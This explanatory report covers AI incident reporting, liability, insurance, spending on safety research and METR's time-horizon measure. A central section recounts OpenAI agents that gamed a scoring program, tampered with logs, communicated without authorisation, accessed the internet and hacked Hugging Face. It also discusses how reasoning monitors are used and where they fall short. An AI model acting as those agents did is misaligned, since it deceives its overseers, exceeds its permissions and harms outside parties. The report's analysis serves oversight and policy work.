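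In a more encouraging example, large internet companies agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it is down for longer, engineers can delay new features until it is reliable again. Kroll and colleagues point out that this works because managers have committed themselves beforehand and because downtime costs the company money. Reporting duties and liability matter because harm to outsiders often costs the company nothing.

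### The AI Incident Database

Aviation became safer partly because investigators published their findings. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not punish them. The AI Incident Database, which the computer scientist Sean McGregor launched in 2020, is an attempt to build a similar record for AI. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors check that it describes a harm or near-harm in which an AI system seems to have played a part. They then open a new incident or add the report to an existing one, so twenty articles about one crash count as one incident.

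This method works best for harms that are visible and newsworthy. The database will include a fatal driverless-car crash, but probably not the case of an older applicant whom hiring software rejected without her knowledge. Its contents also depend on what journalists cover and which languages the editors read. Because nobody knows how often people use each system without trouble, a rising yearly count may reflect wider use or more reporting rather than more dangerous systems.

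Serious incidents can also stay secret for months. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026, which the public learned about in September. The companies involved often hold the only records, so a voluntary public database cannot replace a duty to report.

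### Reporting duties in California and the EU

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has also required them since January 2026, when SB 53, its law on frontier developers, took effect.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
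|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Developers of models with "systemic risk" |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" |
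| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* is the source for the EU penalties. The Commission has tried to make companies less afraid to report incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that filing a report is not an admission of fault.

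Both laws define reportable incidents narrowly. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft guidance would count a breach of rights only if it was significant and widespread, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The draft gives discriminatory recruitment software as an example, but a single unfair rejection would not qualify.

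Near misses therefore mostly fall outside both laws, although aviation investigators find them the most useful because they reveal a fault before anyone dies. Coverage is also weak for models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with both laws, covers internal models only in some cases. US federal law imposes no duty to report on internal models or incidents, as the think tank IAPS notes in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*.

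### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face looking for the answers to a set of difficult cybersecurity exercises. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The dates below come from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026).

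| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known unauthorised message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after another alarm |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after partial repairs |
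| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models and finds one last copy still running |

OpenAI learned that it was responsible about a week after the break-in ended, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. One of OpenAI's teams had seen related behaviour almost eight weeks before that discovery. OpenAI admits that this information did not reach the leaders who handled the July alarm, and that some early signals should have triggered a faster response.

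Vaughan and Leveson would recognise this pattern. Staff saw repeated warnings, nothing terrible followed at once, and the tests continued. The people with the authority to stop the tests also lacked information that their colleagues had. Another alarm would not have helped much unless someone had a duty to act on it.

### METR's investigation

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR also states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

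The Washington Examiner reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, says in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the agents found a way to cheat on the exercises within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, including by trying to tamper with logs. METR concluded that the attack probably grew out of these efforts. It also found that some agents described their actions as unethical and carried on.

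OpenAI's analysis supports the link with scoring. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board were among those 198. The attack did not raise the agents' scores, because OpenAI's scoring program did not check for what they were trying to fake.

METR's investigation was independent, but it did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of the company's own inquiry. An aviation investigator would normally examine all three and would have a legal right to the evidence, whereas METR relied on an invitation from the company. METR has called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the worst ones investigated in depth, ideally by outsiders, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

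### Misaligned agents or a careless company?

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, to assess the science of AI. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) discusses the breach. Researchers had warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let it do so. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and the panel's co-chair, said that all three had now come together outside a laboratory exercise. The panel judged that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities, and that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

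One breach is not enough evidence to support that last phrase. The panel says, more cautiously, that stopping these agents does not prove people could stop more capable ones. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel's brief, does not estimate the probability of a severe loss of control or make recommendations. It notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good argument for sharing reports internationally.

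In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treats corporate failures as an unexplained problem inside the model. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had set it up to do, since the company gave it a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach that goal and enforced its rules weakly. They also warn against reading an agent's written reasoning as evidence of human-like motives. Nguyen and colleagues agree that talk of "rogue" agents helps the company, and stress that OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules for some of this work. They also note that OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had raised concerns about its internal processes, although that does not prove the concerns were the reason.

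OpenAI's evidence gives the critics considerable support. The tests ran without protections that its public products have, and adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and software made similar behaviour more than 100 times rarer. The company also says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the breach.

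But better management would not have removed the technical problem. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during training, so its training methods were producing behaviour it did not want. A company can be responsible for behaviour it does not yet know how to prevent. The two explanations matter mainly because they lead to different remedies, and this breach required both better training and stricter management.

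### What OpenAI changed

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Under the company's new procedure, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring software must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the work. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

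OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. This adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A known weakness of the method is that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determines its behaviour.

The August measures did not prevent another failure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains these models with no live internet connection, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff,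 and another before release. These substantial changes came within five months of the breach, faster than any new law, but they are voluntary, and OpenAI could relax them under pressure from competitors.

### Liability as an incentive

Liability requires whoever is legally responsible for a harm to pay for it. Besides compensating victims, it gives companies a reason to prevent harm. A company that expects to pay $1 million a year in damages will spend $200,000 on a safeguard that halves the number of accidents.

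In an ordinary American negligence case, the victim must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their loss. Each can be hard to prove with AI. Few agreed standards define reasonable care in testing an agent, and the company usually holds the records that could prove the cause. Criminal law on hacking sets a higher bar because, as the security researcher Marcus Hutchins points out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the offence requires someone to have acted knowingly.

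Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes the simpler rule of strict liability for harm from advanced AI, under which a victim need not prove carelessness. American courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in this group because no precaution can remove all of its risk to digital infrastructure. One obstacle is that courts usually exclude activities in common use, and more than a billion people use AI. The argument is stronger when applied to the testing of hacking agents, which very few companies do.

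The Hugging Face breach will test some of these ideas. A public interest group has sued OpenAI in California for failing to restrain agents it allegedly knew were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The US Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are investigating. Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, as Law360 reports in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

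### Meta, YouTube and Character.AI

Social media shows how slowly liability can work. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their products and awarded a young woman $6 million. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. The Los Angeles plaintiff got past Section 230 by blaming the products' design instead of users' posts. The verdicts came more than a decade after smartphones made social media part of many teenagers' lives.

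Six million dollars is trivial for companies of this size. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion. But thousands of other families and school districts have sued, and lawyers use early verdicts to estimate what the remaining cases are worth. If many of those cases succeed, redesigning the products may become cheaper than defending them in court.

Lawsuits over chatbots moved faster. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Other families also sued. In November 2025 the company stopped open-ended conversations for users under 18, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the cases. The timing suggests that the threat of liability changed the product,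 though the company also faced new laws and bad publicity.

Character.AI, which investors had once valued at more than $1 billion, then went bankrupt, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026). In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for its platform, according to Character.AI's announcement. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, but anyone with an unpaid claim must now compete with other creditors for what is left. A company with no assets left to lose also has little financial reason to prevent further harm.

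### Why very large harms defeat liability

Bankruptcy limits what any company can be made to pay. If *p* is the yearly chance of an accident, *q* the chance that victims win in court, *H* the harm and *A* the company's assets, the company's expected payment each year is

*p* × *q* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*).

Suppose a company has assets of $10 billion and victims always win, so *q* is 1.

| | Ordinary accident | Catastrophe |
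|---|---|---|
| Harm | $10 million | $1 trillion |
| Yearly chance | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Company's expected payment per year | $1 million | $10 million |
| Yearly cost of a safeguard that halves the chance | $200,000 | $100 million |
| What the safeguard saves the company | $500,000 | $5 million |
| What it saves everyone together | $500,000 | $500 million |

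The company will buy the safeguard against ordinary accidents but not the one against catastrophe, which would cost it $100 million and save it only $5 million, although society would gain $500 million. If victims win only half their cases, the company's incentive to buy each safeguard is halved.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt calls rare and extreme harms of this kind "algorithmic black swans". In a 2024 article of that name, Kolt argues that market forces are unlikely to prevent them, because AI companies do not bear the cost of harms spread across a whole society. If AI-written propaganda slowly weakened trust in elections, no individual voter could prove a loss or identify the company that caused it. Kolt therefore wants regulators to prepare for such events as public health agencies prepare for pandemics.

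Another legal scholar, Gabriel Weil, has proposed that when a company causes a minor harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the disaster that did not happen. The company would then pay before an actual disaster could leave it unable to. But a court would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, which is difficult. The UN panel declined to estimate the probability of severe loss of control even after studying the Hugging Face breach in detail.

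### Insurance

Governments could also require AI developers to carry insurance. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. According to Tucker and colleagues, the UN panel's brief also suggests that insurers could encourage safer behaviour.

Nuclear power offers a precedent. Under a 1957 law, American reactor operators must buy private insurance, which now covers about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion, so each has a stake in how safely the others work. The law also caps their liability and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any larger loss, so the public in effect carries the risk of the worst accidents.

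AI would be harder to insure. Insurers set prices from past losses, and they have no record of AI catastrophes. One faulty model can also harm thousands of customers at once, whereas house fires in different cities rarely happen together. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, which suggests that they did not yet know how to price them. A legal requirement to carry insurance might push insurers to develop better tests, but if the requirement came first, insurers could charge prices that only the largest developers could afford or sell policies that excluded the most serious harms.

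## How much research, staff and money goes to safety

Audits, trials and investigations all need people and money. If safeguards are growing more slowly than AI's abilities, one likely sign is that much less effort goes into safety work than into capability work. A large budget can still produce a useless safeguard, but papers, staff and spending are easier to count than safety itself.

### Research papers

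The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO trained a program to recognise AI safety articles in a large collection of research with English titles and abstracts. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The output of safety articles grew by 312% over that period.

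Growth of 312% means that researchers published 4.12 times as many safety articles in 2023 as in 2018. Spread over five years, that is about 33% a year (4.12^(1/5) ≈ 1.33). But safety's share of AI research depends on two growth rates:

new share = old share × (1 + growth of safety research) / (1 + growth of all AI research).

If safety research and AI research as a whole both grow by 33% a year, safety's share stays at 2%. If AI research as a whole grows by only 20% a year, that share will take about 16 years to reach 10%.

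ETO's newer figures, for 2019 to 2024, show which of these cases is closer to the truth. The table combines ETO's counts of safety articles and all AI articles for the five countries that published the most on safety.

| Country | Safety articles | Share of the country's AI articles | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
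| China | 6,772 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| India | 2,327 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research overall in all five countries, so its share rose. The share roughly doubled in China, though from a low base, and rose by about a quarter in the United States. The same data imply a worldwide share of around 3%, but this is not good evidence of a rise from the earlier 2%, because ETO changed its author data and its classification of research fields in the meantime (ETO, *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*).

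A count of AI safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) shows a much steeper rise. A language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
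| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

### Why the counts differ

The 8.3% and 2% figures differ mostly because they cover different years. From 2019 to 2023, safety papers made up 0.9% of those accepted at the three conferences, which is less than ETO's figure for almost the same period. Most of the growth came after 2023.

ETO's share was higher in those earlier years because it defines safety more broadly. ETO counts any research focused on making AI systems do their job with few harmful side effects, including work on bias and on explaining a system's decisions. The conference count puts bias and most work on explanations in separate categories and reserves "safety" for work on advanced models and systems that pursue the wrong goals. A paper on making the hiring program fairer to older applicants would probably count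 as safety research for ETO but not in the conference count. Roytburg and Miller's figure differs again because it combines safety and ethics, which together accounted for 6.3% of the papers in their twelve-conference sample.

Safety's share of research also depends on which papers are counted. Roughly a tenth of the AI research in ETO's collection applies AI to medicine, and most of those authors use the technology rather than advance it. Including their papers makes safety's share smaller. The three conferences are closer to the work that makes AI more capable, so they are better for comparing safety work with capability work. However, leading companies do much of their research in secret, and neither count includes it.

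The conference figures may also exaggerate the recent rise. The categories overlap, and a model that classifies papers from their abstracts alone can count a paper as safety research because of fashionable wording. Still, wording alone can't explain an increase from 9 papers to 999. Most of the newcomers work outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available.

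Both counts are poor measures of social science. Only 26 of the 2,328 conference papers, about 1%, were mainly about policy and governance, compared with 657 on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. But a law professor would rarely send an article on liability to a machine-learning conference, and the trials on political persuasion and sycophancy appeared in *Science*. ETO's definition also tends to exclude policy research because ETO considers it mostly about the incentives of the people who build AI rather than the systems themselves. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences alone, so the low count of 26 reflects where this work is published more than how much of it exists.

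### Staff

A 2025 estimate counts about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance research and campaigning, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It is based on a search for relevant organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and a judgement of how many people at each worked on safety after looking at their websites. Technical staff grew by about 26% a year over those three years, compared with 21% a year on a curve fitted to the years since 2010. The fivefold rise in non-technical staff may partly reflect a more thorough search.

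This method counts only people at organisations known for AI safety. It misses many academics who spend part of their time on the subject, several Chinese groups, and Data & Society, which produced one of the main studies of impact assessments. It also depends on guesses about each organisation. A researcher at one Californian centre listed with 10 technical staff put the number at about 18. A member of a British centre listed with 25 non-technical staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

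The best-known comparison for the companies themselves is Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026). Olson describes investment in safety jobs as "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems, and calls the headcount a rough estimate. According to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary on the news digest site Mentat, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, but the column doesn't disclose how they were counted. The summary also gives reported team sizes of roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, so there are very large differences between companies behind the average.

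The 2025 estimate put OpenAI's technical safety staff at only 15, plus 10 in governance. Hiring is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference within a year. The lower figure was meant to cover teams that work full-time on technical safety, while the higher one may include people who test products, enforce rules against misuse or write policy. Headcounts from these companies are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which jobs they include.

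Dividing by the whole workforce is also a problem because many employees do neither safety nor capability work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If a company hires more salespeople, the safety share of its staff falls even if the balance between safety and capability researchers stays the same. The ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers would be more informative.

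### Money and computing power

Governments have paid for some of the best-known safety work. Britain gave the body that became its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023, and the US Congress provided up to $10 million for an American counterpart in 2024. Both sums were initial funding, not current annual budgets. Government money for AI safety overtook charitable money around that time. Investors have since put about $268 million into safety start-ups.

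AI companies spend far more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as in the same quarter of 2025. The paper draws on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. The spending comes to about $61 million a day, so the British institute's initial funding would cover two days of it and the American institute's would cover four hours.

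Larger figures are in circulation, but they measure different things:

- Amazon said in February 2026 that it expected to make about $200 billion of capital investments that year. Much of this was for AI data centres, though the total also covers warehouses and other equipment.
- Anthropic has committed itself to roughly $800 billion of computing costs, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The company will pay this over several years, and it had $131 billion on hand.
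- Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion in 2026, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. A valuation is what investors think a company is worth, and the company cannot spend it.

None of these totals is purely capability spending, because companies also use computing power to answer customers' questions and do safety research. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety. Gan points out that this figure covers a single week and relies on best-effort labels, and that Anthropic does not plan its computing by individual task.

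The estimate still allows a rough calculation of Anthropic's spending on safety computing. Gan reports that about 60% of the company's 2025 computing budget went to research and development. If that share held in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion on computing for research that quarter, and the estimated 6% for safety comes to about $200 million. One company may therefore spend more on safety computing in a quarter than Britain first gave its institute. Comparing only public and charitable safety budgets with all AI investment omits this spending and overstates the imbalance. The $200 million also suggests that a developer controls much of the field's resources and chooses which risks they are used to study.

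In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Because the pledge was based on 2023 capacity, it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI's capacity grew. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If OpenAI's capacity grew at that rate, its 2023 total would be less than 3% of its capacity three years later, and the pledged fifth would be under 0.6%. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in May 2024.

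In 2024, Bengio and other researchers proposed that companies devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, but the proposal covers a wider range of work and counts money as well as computing.

### How much would be enough?

Even a small share of research, staff and money may be enough for AI safety. Airlines spend much more on fuel than on accident investigation, but this doesn't mean that flying is unsafe. Deciding how much society should spend on AI safety requires comparing the cost of safety work with the harm it prevents.

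The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, built a simple model for this purpose. It covers a period of ten years, at the end of which AI may kill everyone. Until then, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. If they spend *x*, the risk is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α is the effectiveness of the spending. People should keep spending until another dollar on safety is worth no more to them than a dollar of consumption.

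Jones's main case makes these assumptions:

- The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, the figure that US agencies use for safety rules. This is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.
- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

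In Jones's model, the best policy is for the United States to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk is 0.5%, or a life is worth $5 million, the best amount is 8.3%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In most of the remaining runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

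These results look too high for the assumptions behind them. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per American, and in the main case spending it lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, this reduction is worth $25,000 per person, less than a third of the cost. The discrepancy seems to come from the units. One unit of income in the equations is ten years' worth, but a life is valued at 180 units, and the figure of 180 is in years of consumption. This makes a life worth ten times too much relative to income.

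When both quantities are in the same units, the main case justifies no spending, and spending 15.8% of GDP is justified at a risk of 10%, not 1%. The corrected model still supports large budgets for anyone who thinks the risk is high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the model justifies spending 8.3% of GDP.

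The answer also depends on how much the next few billion dollars would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by at least one in 3.4 million. The main case assumes that the first billion lowers it by only about one in 9 million. Cheap precautions that developers have neglected might lower it by much more, and spending should then rise well above today's level even if the risk is 1%.

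*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses another economic model and finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to eliminate the risk, even on very low estimates of that risk. It calls underinvestment "colossal" because only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. But the 10% figure assumes that the risk disappears completely, which no research programme can offer. The gap between the two figures also doesn't measure a shortfall, because one is a share of consumption and the other is a share of publications.

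Gan's model concerns computing power, which companies can redirect faster than a country can redirect its GDP. A developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Moving more into safety research, especially early on, builds knowledge that reduces the danger from every later AI model. If the extra computing power comes from a limited cut in service to customers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another.

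The extra computing could instead come from capability research. That delays better AI models but gives safety researchers more time before each new level of ability arrives. Which source is better depends partly on how much computing the developer already uses for research. Anthropic spent at least 73% of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 on something other than serving paying customers. At that level, capability research is the better source according to the model.

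The starting risks of 75% and 25% are assumptions. Gan also assumed how effective safety research is, choosing a value at which a twelve-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, in line with another group's judgement about strict safety rules. If safety research is less effective than assumed, the same computing power would prevent less harm. In the extreme case where it produces no useful knowledge, moving computing power to it from capability research would raise the risk, because slower progress would mean more months of exposure at each dangerous level of ability.

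## How fast AI abilities and safeguards improve

Extra spending on safety helps only if it improves safeguards. To find out whether it does, researchers have to measure what AI systems can do each year and how often they cause harm. Researchers have a widely used measure of ability, but it covers a narrow range of work. For safeguards, they have scattered figures, few of which measure harm.

### How METR measures a time horizon

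METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face breach, measures ability by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically.
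2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.
3. The model attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

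The curve has the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is two hours and *b* is 1. The model then has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute one and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model with this horizon can't necessarily do everything an experienced employee does in two hours, because METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, like a newly hired contractor, and real jobs rarely have measures of success as clear as those in METR's tasks.

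### A doubling every 3.6 months

METR has published several estimates of how fast the horizon grows. The first three in this table come from its *Time Horizon 1.1*, which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, larger set of tasks | 131 days | 7-fold |
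| Since 2024, larger set of tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The newest estimate comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). A doubling every 3.6 months means about tenfold growth in a year (2^(12/3.6)).

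This has surprised even people who follow the figures closely. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By November the horizon was already around 40 hours, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

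The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of the tasks and METR had few long ones left to test it with. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

### Independent checks of the trend

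METR treats each task's human time as exact, even when only one or two people finished the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty in these times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

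The trend is more reliable because a consistent error cancels out. If METR's times were all half what they should be, horizons of one, two and four hours should be two, four and eight, and the horizon would still double at each step. An error that varies with task length would not cancel out. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, long tasks would look shorter than they are and growth would look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

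Equal multiples of the horizon may also not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Some of the apparent acceleration in those years may therefore come from the scale. This does not explain the growth since then, from an hour to a week.

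### Judgement and real work

METR's November update also tested work that a program cannot score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

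The difference is probably due to training, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers and works best where a computer can check them. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other work may not have sped up as much.

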